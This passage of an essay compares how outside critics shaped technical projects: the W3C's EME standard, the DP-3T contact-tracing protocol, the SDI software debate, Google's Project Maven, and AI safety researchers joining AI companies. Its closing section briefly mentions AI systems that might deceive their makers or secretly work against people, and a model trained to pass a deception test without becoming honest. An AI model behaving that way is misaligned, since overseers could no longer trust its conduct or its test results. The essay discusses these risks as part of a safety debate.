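EFF's appeal was the first against a director's decision in W3C's history. It needed support from 5% of the members, or about 24, to force a vote, and it got enough. W3C (2017) reports that 108 members (58% of those who took part) supported the decision to publish, 57 (31%) opposed it and 20 abstained. More than half of the membership didn't vote.

These figures don't show how many members opposed the covenant. EFF had wanted W3C to ask whether members should negotiate a covenant before EME became a standard, but the vote was on the director's decision. A company that wanted both EME and the covenant might have voted with the 108 to avoid losing EME.

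W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. EFF wrote in its resignation letter that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and said they wished their employers were on the other side. If that is true, EFF had persuaded many of the engineers, but they weren't free to vote as they liked.

EFF and the other critics changed some of the design. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, credits critics of the early drafts with improvements in security, privacy and accessibility. The finished standard forbids decryption modules from making their own network connections and requires that users be able to clear the data the modules store. The last round of objections achieved less. Berners-Lee mostly had the editors gather existing rules in one place and explain them better. W3C also admitted that the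 standard's protections could not be fully enforced, because the modules were closed to inspection.

The companies lost little by accepting these changes, whereas the covenant would have taken away one of their grounds for suing. Jaffe also thought the intensity of the argument showed W3C "in its best light". EFF had therefore given some legitimacy to a process whose result it opposed, though its public resignation must have reduced the effect.

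### How phones can find a contact without a central record

Contact tracers normally ask patients whom they have met, then phone those people. In early 2020 this was too slow for COVID-19. Researchers estimated that about half of all transmission happened in the few days before the infected person had symptoms, and patients could not name strangers who had sat near them on a train. Governments hoped phones could help, but a careless design would give governments a record of who met whom across the country.

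Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T) is a protocol for warning people without creating that record. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of it. The designers came from universities and research institutes across Europe and included Bart Preneel and Kenneth Paterson, who five years later signed the letter asking for seats in the European Commission's work on encryption. The designers supported contact tracing but objected to systems that revealed more than the task required.

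The simplest version works like this:

1. Each phone starts with a random secret number, called a seed. Every day it makes a new seed by putting the old one through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The phone uses the day's seed to generate a set of identifiers, which look random to anyone without the seed. If it changes identifier every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day. It broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order.
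3. Nearby phones record the identifiers they hear, with the date and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
4. If the owner tests positive, the health authority authorises her to upload the seed from the first day on which she was infectious. Her phone then picks a new random seed, so that nobody can use the old one to follow her afterwards.
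5. Every other phone downloads the seed, recreates her identifiers and looks for them among those it has heard. If it finds enough close contact, it warns its owner.

Suppose Alice sits beside Bob on a train for half an hour on Tuesday, and his phone records two of her identifiers. On Thursday she tests positive and uploads Tuesday's seed. Bob's phone recreates all 96 of her Tuesday identifiers, finds the two it recorded and warns him. The server has received one number from Alice and no information about Bob. Nobody can use Tuesday's seed to work out her identifiers for Monday.

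The method also uses little data. Each patient adds 34 bytes to the download, so 10,000 new patients in a day would add 340 kilobytes.

In the first version, the seed links all of Alice's identifiers from Tuesday onwards, so someone who had placed Bluetooth receivers around a town could use it to reconstruct her movements. The second version gives each identifier its own random seed, so the identifiers can't be linked this way. Alice can also leave out any period she wants to keep private, such as Monday morning. This version protects her better, but every phone has to download more data.

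### The break with PEPP-PT

A central system reverses the matching. The patient uploads the identifiers that her phone has heard, and the server works out whom to warn.

| | Central server | DP-3T |
|---|---|---|
| What a patient uploads | Identifiers her phone heard from others | Seeds for the identifiers her own phone sent |
| Who looks for matches | The server | Each phone |
| What the authority can learn | Which identifiers were near a patient | Which seeds belong to patients, but not whom they met |
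| What other users can learn | Little beyond their own warnings | Identifiers that patients' phones sent |

Several members of a larger European project, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), formed the DP-3T group to offer a decentralised alternative, according to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), a survey of contact-tracing systems. Under PEPP-PT's own scheme, the health authorities generated everyone's identifiers. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), which proposes a rival protocol, says that anyone with the authorities' keys could then track every registered user.

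The two groups split in mid-April 2020. PEPP-PT removed its references to DP-3T from its website, and several institutions behind DP-3T left PEPP-PT, complaining that it was not open enough about its plans. On 19 April, about 300 researchers published a joint statement on contact tracing. They accepted that apps might help, but asked governments to reject any system that would allow large-scale surveillance. They wanted apps to be voluntary, open to public inspection and limited to COVID-19. They also said that designers should choose the most private way to build each part of the system.

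The cryptographers withdrew from one project but kept working on another. Because they had published their own design, governments could adopt it instead. When EFF left W3C, it had no alternative method of showing films to offer the companies, and didn't want to offer one.

### Apple and Google decide the matter

On 10 April Apple and Google had announced a joint system for iPhones and Android phones. Troncoso and colleagues call it very similar to their third version, in which a phone picks a new random seed every few hours. The companies' system used the same seed for a whole day, which made patients easier to follow than with the two or four hours the cryptographers recommended.

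The resemblance doesn't prove that the cryptographers persuaded Apple and Google. DP-3T's first public version appeared on 3 April, only a week before the announcement, and American groups were working on similar protocols. The companies also had their own reasons to avoid running or supplying a central database of people's contacts.

The announcement still transformed the cryptographers' position. iPhones normally restrict an app's use of Bluetooth when the app is in the background, so a tracing app using ordinary Bluetooth would miss many contacts. Apple and Google provided a way around this only for apps that did the matching on the phone. Switzerland released a pilot of its SwissCovid app on 25 May, and *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) identifies it as the first official app to use the companies' system.

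Other governments had to weigh whether to use a central server. Germany had favoured one but changed its mind in late April. Britain tested its own central app on the Isle of Wight, found that it failed to detect most iPhones, and abandoned it in June. France asked Apple to relax its Bluetooth restrictions. Apple refused, but France launched its central app, StopCovid, anyway.

This result came about because two companies made it hard for elected governments to get the design they wanted. The companies happened to agree with the cryptographers about privacy, but they could have used the same power to insist on something worse.

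### "A dangerous oxymoron"

Some researchers thought the argument about servers distracted from a more basic problem. On 21 April 2020, 14 specialists in cryptography, security and law published *Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore* ("Anonymous tracing, a dangerous oxymoron"), a paper for the general public (Bonnetain, Canteaut et al., 2020). Many of them worked for Inria, the French research institute whose head was promoting StopCovid. One, Serge Vaudenay, worked at EPFL in Lausanne, as did several of DP-3T's designers.

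They explain that these systems use pseudonyms, which don't make people anonymous. "Mr Dupont is ill" names a person, while "439Hxs is ill" uses a pseudonym. Only a statement such as "50,437 people in the Paris region are ill" is anonymous. Anyone who knows more, such as where a phone was when it sent 439Hxs, may be able to work out who owns the phone.

The paper then gives 15 scenarios, most of which need no technical skill:

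- A man who leaves home only to visit the local grocer gets a warning, and concludes that the grocer is ill.
- A company switches on a spare phone only during a job interview. If the phone later gets a warning, the company knows that the candidate has tested positive, and hires someone else.
- A man with symptoms ties his phone to his dog and lets it run around a park. He tests positive the next day, and everyone the dog passed gets a warning.
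- A foreign agent sends someone with symptoms round the bars where a submarine's crew drink. Five sailors get warnings and the submarine can't leave port.
- A gambler uses equipment that picks up Bluetooth signals near a medical laboratory and repeats them beside a star footballer. The footballer gets a warning and misses the match, and the gambler wins his bet against the team.

No choice of server prevents the interview trick, because the spare phone was near someone who turned out to be infected, and the app is meant to send a warning in that case. A designer who blocked that warning would also block it for an honest user who had met only one infected person.

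Other attacks depend on the design, and the authors don't think that decentralisation is always better. A decentralised system prevents the authority from studying patients' contacts. But because it lets every phone recognise patients' identifiers, snoopers can more easily build a private list of who was ill. The authors also thought the gambler's trick would be very easy with DP-3T and slightly harder with ROBERT, the central protocol that Inria helped to develop. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), another critique from that April, also criticises DP-3T for protecting the people who receive warnings better than it protects the patients.

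Bonnetain and colleagues said they were not competent to judge whether an app would slow the epidemic. They wanted somebody to estimate the benefit so that the public and politicians could weigh it against the risks. They thought cryptography could solve only a small part of the problem. One of them, Véronique Cortier, continued the criticism later in her slides, *Risques et limites des applications de traçage covid-19*. She quotes a promise by Inria's head that nobody, not even the state, could get a list of people who had tested positive, and adds "Vraiment ?!" ("Really?!").

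### What the designers could answer

The designers had defenses against some of these attacks. Only a patient with the health authority's approval should be able to trigger warnings, so the submarine plot requires someone who is infected. In the second version of DP-3T, phones also record the time slot in which they heard an identifier, so an attacker can't record a signal in the morning and replay it successfully in the afternoon, although he can still relay signals immediately.

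They also tried to hinder distant eavesdroppers, who can pick up Bluetooth from far beyond the few metres that matter for infection. A phone can split each identifier into pieces and broadcast them one after another, so that a receiver has to stay in range long enough to collect several. Mayank Varia wanted the same kind of secret sharing for decryption keys. Splitting identifiers would hinder someone who drives past with an antenna, but not an interviewer who sits opposite a candidate for an hour.

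The designers tried to limit the damage from the remaining risks. They said that nobody could use the system to track people who had not reported a positive test, and that anyone who wanted to track patients could do so only where they had installed receivers. The server held too little data for any court or government to obtain people's contacts from it. The system would gradually stop working after the epidemic, as people stopped uploading seeds and phones deleted their old records.

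These replies are good answers to a person who fears the state, but weaker ones to a person who fears her employer or her neighbours. The French paper was right that no protocol could remove the danger from employers and neighbours, but it described what could happen without estimating how often it would. In its interview scenario, the company learns something only if the candidate uses the app, tests positive within about two weeks and chooses to report it.

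The designers published their drafts, which let critics outside the team influence the design too. They changed the drafts repeatedly between April and May and credited many of the changes to public comments.

### Infections averted in England and Wales

After abandoning its centralised app, the British government launched a new one for England and Wales in September 2020, using Apple and Google's system. Chris Wymant and colleagues studied its effect over the first three months in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, published in *Nature* in 2021. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers.

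The researchers estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. First, they used a model that combined the number of warnings with assumptions about how many recipients were infected and how much they then stayed at home. This gave an estimate of 284,000, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. They also compared neighbouring areas that had different numbers of users but were otherwise similar, which gave an estimate of 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

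The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain they are. People who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the comparison between areas too favourable to the app. The model avoids this problem but depends on how well people obeyed the warnings, which is hard to measure. Even the lowest figure is substantial, so matching on phones evidently didn't make tracing useless. The study can't show whether a central app would have averted more cases, and it wasn't designed to count job candidates or footballers harmed by misuse.

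### What each group could bargain with

A critic's advice is more likely to change a design if ignoring it would cost the people in charge something. EFF and the DP-3T group differed in almost every respect that could create such a cost:

| | EFF at W3C | The DP-3T group |
|---|---|---|
| A working alternative | None that the film industry wanted | A complete protocol, free for anyone to use |
| A platform the project needed | Browser makers supported EME | Apple and Google backed a similar design |
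| A deadline | Browsers already had EME, so the companies could wait | Governments wanted apps within weeks |
| A formal say | One vote among more than 400 members | None over national governments |
| What they asked for | A promise that gave up a legal right | A different way to do the same job |

EFF's only offer was to stop objecting. That was worth little to the companies, because the director could overrule an objection and the companies were already using EME. The W3C vote didn't help much either, because the objectors needed a majority of those voting. In the dispute over TLS 1.3, an evenly split room was enough to keep static keys out of the standard.

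The cryptographers' protocol, DP-3T, mattered partly because governments were in a hurry. A health minister who heard only that a central server was dangerous might have used one anyway because he had no alternative. With DP-3T, he could avoid that danger and still have an app by summer.

Still, Apple and Google's control of the platform seems to have mattered most. If they had backed a central server instead, DP-3T would probably have faced the same Bluetooth restrictions that ruined the British app. But controlling a platform only helps if users can't easily switch. The browser maker Mozilla disliked DRM but adopted EME in 2014 because its users could have switched to another browser to watch films. People were much less likely to replace their phones to install a government's tracing app.

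Bargaining power made the critics harder to ignore, but it did not force every government to adopt their design. The French government faced the same deadline and the same two companies, and it could also have used DP-3T, but it kept its central server and accepted that its app would work less well.

### How much two cases can show

The two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference decided the outcome. One difference, unrelated to bargaining, is that the DP-3T group shared the governments' goal and disagreed about the method, while EFF thought W3C should not be helping DRM at all. Officials may listen more readily to critics who want the project to succeed. The French authors were more like EFF, since they doubted whether any version was safe enough, and they didn't stop StopCovid.

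Another possibility is that the cryptographers never won a bargain. If Apple and Google would have chosen matching on phones anyway, the group was lucky in its allies but had little effect on the design. The companies' internal records from March and April 2020 could show whether their engineers worked from DP-3T's drafts or had already settled on their own plan. Germany's change of mind is better evidence of influence because it came a week after the joint statement, but it also followed Apple and Google's announcement.

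Critics sometimes get what they want without joining a project. Apple dropped its photo-scanning tool after outsiders criticized it, probably because it cared what its customers thought. So critics with little bargaining power inside a project may do better to appeal to the people whose trust the project needs.

A project that is still under way could test this explanation. The European expert group on encryption can only advise the Commission, so in that respect it is as weak as EFF was. But W3C's members already had a working system when EFF made its offer, while the Commission is still looking for a safe way to give police access. If bargaining power matters as much as these two cases suggest, the experts will have the most influence before anyone produces a design that governments will accept.

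## Does organised refusal stop a project?

Critics with little bargaining power inside a project may gain some by refusing together. In the 1980s thousands of American scientists pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, but the programme continued. In 2018 thousands of Google employees asked the company to stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google agreed to let the contract lapse, but other companies did the work.

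### A shield run by computers

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. The plan was for satellites to detect Soviet launches and for weapons in orbit and on the ground to destroy the missiles in flight.

Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the programme's own panel on computing, describes how much time there would be to intercept a missile. A missile is easiest to find and hit in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to hit them, as they fall through the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. People could not aim thousands of weapons that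 quickly, so computers would have to run most of the battle.

The software engineer David Parnas joined the panel in May 1985. It paid $1,000 a day, according to Parnas (1988), *SDI*. He did not object to military work in general, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. But he resigned on 28 June and sent the programme eight short essays, later published together as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that he was the first scientist hired by the programme who was known to have quit.

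### Why Parnas would never trust the software

Parnas began by explaining why software is less reliable than bridges. An engineer can test a beam under a few loads and calculate the rest, because slightly more weight bends it only slightly more. A program can work perfectly with one input and fail completely with the next, so being sure of it would require checking every state it can be in, and there are far too many. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no settings has about a trillion states, which a machine checking a million a second would get through in 13 days. With 80 settings, it would need 38 billion years.

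In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it and repairing what breaks. Parnas described how the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and how trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He argued that nobody could repair SDI this way, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could fix a fault.

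The programmers would also have to assume how enemy warheads and decoys looked and moved to decide how often the sensors should take readings and which signals to ignore as noise. The Soviet Union could make those assumptions wrong by changing its warheads or decoys on the day of the attack.

Finally, the system would have to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of it. Parnas had seen software cope with failures only when engineers could predict them from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

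He considered several proposed remedies and rejected them all. One was to prove mathematically that the program was correct, but the programs he had seen proved were all under 500 lines long. Researchers have since proved much longer ones, so that objection is now weaker. His other objection still holds, because a proof shows only that a program does what its specification demands, and nobody could write a specification for an attack that the enemy would design.

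Parnas claimed that nobody could justifiably rely on the system, not that it was certain to fail. For Reagan's purpose, this was just as damaging. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argues that a country that can't trust its shield can't give up deterrence, the threat to strike back with its own nuclear weapons.

### "Good for my laboratory"

Some colleagues agreed with Parnas that the software was impossible, but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. In the last of his eight essays, Parnas responds by asking whether it is honest to accept money that the public is spending because somebody has given people hope. He then says he is no expert on moral or political issues, and leaves the question open.

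Parnas's answer was mainly practical. He thought the Defense Department was bad at buying research because most of the officials who chose the projects had never been successful researchers or built large systems. He had seen contractors take approaches they thought unwise because their customers asked for them, while the customers defended ideas they didn't understand because they thought the contractors believed in them. An expert who takes the money and keeps quiet can therefore legitimise a project by convincing an official that it is sound, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Parnas wanted teams of scientists and engineers to manage the worthwhile research separately.

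Parnas later put the moral point more strongly in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). He says scientists who knew Reagan's shield wasn't real had repeatedly told him "but it is good for my laboratory". He thought they said this without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted. *Obligations*, a student case study from Stanford University, says his rules for a professional are to take responsibility for your actions, not to ignore ethics, and to make sure you are solving a real problem rather than just pleasing your superiors. Even a scientist who thinks missile defence is a good idea could refuse to work on SDI under the last rule alone.

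The Texas Observer (1986) quoted a professor who gave colleagues the opposite advice, which was to get three years of funding first and only "then tell them it won't work". The magazine thought he had a point, since the Pentagon might listen to research it had funded. The Pentagon had at first dismissed findings about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war, because they came from known supporters of arms control.

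Parnas's own career gives the professor some support, because it shows that critics can sometimes stop a military project from inside. In 1971 the Navy asked Parnas to review a new computer, which he found hopelessly designed. He worked with scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, where he became a part-time employee, and after several years they persuaded senior officers that the project was a waste of money. But Parnas did this by saying what was wrong with the computer, whereas the professor planned to spend three years hiding what he already believed.

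### A shield with less to coordinate

Other members of the panel told the *Los Angeles Times* that Parnas had been too hasty, since their job was to explore problems and try to solve them. They met for 17 days that summer, took the name Eastport Study Group and reported in December. They concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology attainable in the next several years, if the programme changed its approach.

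The group thought that most of the contractors' existing designs were not feasible, because they required overly complicated software that nobody could test adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software that would run the battle as an extra, accounting for less than 5% of the cost.

The group preferred a shield whose parts depended less on one another. Satellites would form local battle groups that could act on what they saw, while a central command assessed the overall situation and gave the most important orders. Two battle groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the group found that tight coordination to prevent this sort of waste would improve performance by only about 20% and would make the system much harder to test.

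The group also cited loose coordination in its answer to Parnas on testing. It conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but said the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. People trust those because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's, so if 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80% of the force to do so.

A shield's reliability depends heavily on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose it has 100 weapon platforms, each with a 90% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, and the chance that fewer than 80 will is below one in a thousand. Now suppose instead that they fail only if a shared program crashes, which has a 10% chance of happening during an attack. The average is still 90, but there is a one-in-ten chance that none will work. Testing a few platforms separately can reveal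 their individual weaknesses but might never reveal the shared fault.

Looser coordination removes only some shared faults. Platforms that run the same program share its mistakes, even if they never communicate. If the programmers have guessed wrong about Soviet decoys, every platform may shoot at the decoys. American missiles also have an easier task than the platforms do, because targets on the ground are not redesigned to defeat them.

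Kevin Bowyer's teaching guide *“Star Wars” Revisited* (2002) describes a 1985 debate at MIT between Parnas and Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who had stayed on the panel. Bowyer summarises Parnas's argument as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it". He judges that Seitz did not refute the technical argument.

The two men also judged the shield by different standards. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport group didn't expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect. It wanted a shield good enough to keep a Soviet planner from counting on a successful attack, and a system that nobody fully trusts might still do that. Bowyer notes that Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument as defence secretary in 2001.

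Parnas's resignation probably didn't change the design. The group's report thanks him, along with four other experts, but doesn't credit him with its main idea. The Fletcher Report, an earlier official study, had warned against adding the software last. In 1990 the programme adopted a looser design, Brilliant Pebbles, in which small interceptors would find targets largely on their own, but scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had proposed it. The public row may have made officials take software more seriously, but the people who argued for a simpler design in an official report were those who had stayed.

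### The scientists' pledge

In spring 1985 the SDI's basic research office began recruiting university scientists. It received about 3,000 inquiries and described the response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which they circulated to other universities.

In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces in part, the signers call the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". They argue that a researcher who took part would lend it her university's name at a time when its backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to win support in Congress. The signers hoped to persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme. The organisers were therefore relying on the boycott to deprive it of respectability at least as much as labour.

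By 1986 about 3,850 professors and senior researchers had signed, along with 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. The organisers said a majority of the physicists in the country's 20 leading departments had signed. At what appears to be Princeton, 42 of 56 senior physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians had signed, according to an October 1985 newspaper report, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

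These numbers are better evidence of what the signers thought than of what they gave up. A mathematician who would never have applied for a missile-defence grant lost nothing by signing. Others probably did lose money, as Elliott Lieb of Princeton predicted in the same report. Nobody knows how many of the 6,700 signers would otherwise have applied, so the amount of work the project lost to the pledge is unknown.

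Some scientists objected to the campaign. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, had declined to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it dishonest to lend his credentials to a verdict on research he hadn't studied. *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, from the Online Ethics Center, records that people at a November 1985 seminar in Washington signed a statement supporting the research. Jack Ruina argued in *The Scientist* against organised pressure within universities to refuse the money. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding was itself the result of political pressure.

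Ruina's worry is strongest when the pressure is on people who depend on the signers. A graduate student whose professor has signed may not feel free to apply for SDI money, and a young physicist may fear for her career if three-quarters of her department's senior staff have signed. The pledge itself only encouraged others to join.

### What Congress did

Congress kept increasing SDI's budget, but by less than the administration wanted. For 1986 the administration requested about $3.7 billion and got about $2.75 billion. For 1987 it requested about $4.8 billion for the Defense Department's share and got about $3.2 billion.

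The pledge may have contributed to the cuts. Members of Congress who wanted to spend less could say that thousands of physicists agreed with them. But Congress was also under pressure to reduce the federal deficit, and many members worried that SDI would break the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. No study has separated the pledge's effect from these causes, and the first large cut came while the organisers were still collecting signatures.

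A politician can also dismiss a list of names. When Nobel laureates wrote to oppose a later missile-defence plan, Congressman Curt Weldon replied that "it's easy to get anyone to sign a letter". Parnas's essays were harder to dismiss because they gave reasons that a legislator could put to the programme's managers.

SDI ended in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and refocused it on smaller threats. Work on missile defence continued, and Bowyer cites an estimate that the United States had spent $100 billion on it by 2001. Plans by then assumed an accidental launch or a handful of warheads from a small hostile state, rather than thousands from the Soviet Union. Over 15 years, only six of 20 attempts to hit a target directly had succeeded, and none of the tests had used an evasive target.

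The problem Parnas described also remained. A former employee of the contractor TRW alleged that the company's software could not tell warheads from decoys. Investigators found the programs well designed, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of orbital interceptors with a programme called Golden Dome.

### Google and Project Maven

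The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Machine-learning software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage for an analyst to examine. Google's involvement became widely known in March 2018. The company said the work was for non-offensive purposes, but many of its employees thought the software would eventually help target airstrikes.

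Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April, and the total later reached about 4,000. About a dozen people resigned.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

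Google's employees had several advantages over the scientists. They all worked for one company, which could leave the project on its own. Google was competing for scarce machine-learning experts who could easily find other jobs, so after a dozen employees resigned, it risked losing more. The contract, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, was also tiny for a company with revenue of about $110 billion a year, although managers hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. The scientists, by contrast, opposed a president's favourite programme, and most of its money went to contractors and government laboratories that had not pledged to refuse it.

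But the Pentagon didn't need Google in particular. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also received Maven contracts. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system based on the project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The refusal changed who did the work, as happened when the static-key method went from the IETF to ETSI.

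In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. By December the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff for unclassified work. In April 2026 the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose.

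The employees' bargaining power had also declined, and a company is less likely to keep a promise it made to retain staff once it no longer fears losing them. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Five effects of refusing

People who ask whether refusal "works" often mean only whether it stops the project, but it can have other effects:

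| Effect | Strategic Defense Initiative | Project Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the work | No | It ended Google's part but not the project |
| Delaying it | Possible, if the pledge helped to cause the budget cuts | Not shown, since Google worked until its contract ended |
| Raising its cost | Probably not by much, because other researchers wanted the money | Unknown for the Pentagon; Google gave up possible future contracts |
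| Informing the public | Yes, especially through Parnas's essays | Yes, the protest made a little-known contract national news |
| Moving it elsewhere | To researchers and contractors who hadn't signed | To Palantir and others |

Stopping a project is difficult because almost everyone who could do the work has to refuse. Suppose ten companies could have replaced Google, and each had a 90% chance of turning the Pentagon down. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse is about 35% (0.9^10). In reality, companies influence one another. Google's refusal might have encouraged others to refuse, but it also left a valuable contract for anyone who didn't.

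Refusal makes a project more expensive if the people who remain work more slowly or charge more. This matters most to a buyer with little money. If Maven's next contractor had charged 30% more for $10 million of work, the Pentagon would hardly have noticed the extra $3 million. Google potentially lost more, because the principles it adopted after the protest also made it harder to bid for other military work.

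Refusal is most informative when the refuser knows something that outsiders don't. Parnas had seen the programme from inside and published his reasoning, so other experts could check it. The scientists' pledge gave Congress simpler but still useful evidence that the enthusiasm the SDI office had advertised was far from universal. Publicity can also fade. Parnas disliked symbolic gestures because people "think you have accomplished something and relax", and Google's critics may have relaxed once the company had published its principles.

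Moving the work to another supplier can increase or reduce the harm. Google might have put limits on Maven that a more willing supplier would not, although its contract gave outsiders no way to find out. But a less capable supplier's system may do less harm because it works less well. Judging the result would require comparing the two suppliers' software and terms of use, much of which is secret.

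For a critic who feared that SDI would provoke a new arms race with Moscow, a few years' delay was almost as good as cancellation, because the Soviet Union collapsed less than nine years after Reagan's speech, before any SDI weapon had entered service. Technical difficulty caused much of that delay, and budget cuts caused some of it. The signers deserve at most part of the credit for the cuts.

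## Should safety researchers work inside AI companies?

Some AI researchers object to the main aim of the companies that might hire them, whereas Google's employees objected to one contract. These researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors are working towards such systems and also employ researchers to make them safe. So a worried researcher usually has to choose an employer, rather than decide whether to help with a single design.

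*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, calls working at one an important option whose impact is hard to assess. A forum post introducing the guide adds that people could do substantial harm in these jobs and should probably avoid some of them.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their makers. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He explains his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

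He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to "get lucky", or to have weaker AI systems quickly do the safety research that people haven't managed, even though those systems might secretly be working against people. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not yet let any of these companies build superintelligence.

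Carlsmith had written about AI development from a distance for years. He joined an AI company partly to see how that development worked in practice and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods to use. Safety researchers at a company can also study its most advanced models, sometimes before anyone outside can.

He also hoped to influence what the company did. He thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to set standards that others copy, show the public when a model behaves alarmingly, and support regulation. He judges that the chance of Anthropic doing these things outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic doing them even if that would cripple its business. This limit matters because a company might take the cheap precautions even if none of its employees were worried.

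Carlsmith thinks a particular job can do good even at a company that does harm overall. A new employee normally adds to whatever the company is already doing, so she needs a specific reason to expect her own work to be different. He believes several safety researchers he knows have one. One objection to his own work is that the worst danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He takes this seriously but still thinks the work is worth trying.

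### If the company goes ahead anyway

Carlsmith doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it instead, and he warns that people can misuse this argument when they just want to take part.

He also considers whether Anthropic should stop because it would like every company to stop. He answers that some competitors seem determined to go ahead regardless, so Anthropic would not be stopping as part of a shared policy. This answer was stronger in 2025 than it is now. *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need to slow down together. It is easy to agree in public,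 but Altman's statement makes it harder to assume that OpenAI would refuse any deal.

The argument about replaceability also depends on what a worried researcher does after turning down a safety job. If she can't get funding to do safety research elsewhere, the field loses her work altogether. Opponents reply that anyone good enough for these companies can usually find useful work outside them, in government or at independent research groups. Two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026, and could not have done so as independently if all their researchers had worked there.

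Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI. They may come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and a single failure there could affect them all. He joined anyway because he thought the job suited him particularly well.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Opponents of these jobs argue that a safety technique often makes the product better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. This helped make models less offensive and more obedient, and also made chatbots much easier to sell. A company can spend the income on a more powerful model.

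Other safety work has less commercial value. For example, nobody buys a test that catches a model deceiving its users. But a company could train its next model to pass that test without making the model honest.

Safety staff can also make an employer look more responsible than it is. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes this complaint about job advertisements, including one that describes Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company". Carlsmith tried to limit the problem by publishing his disagreements with the company when he joined, but most people who hear that a well-known critic now works there won't read his essay.

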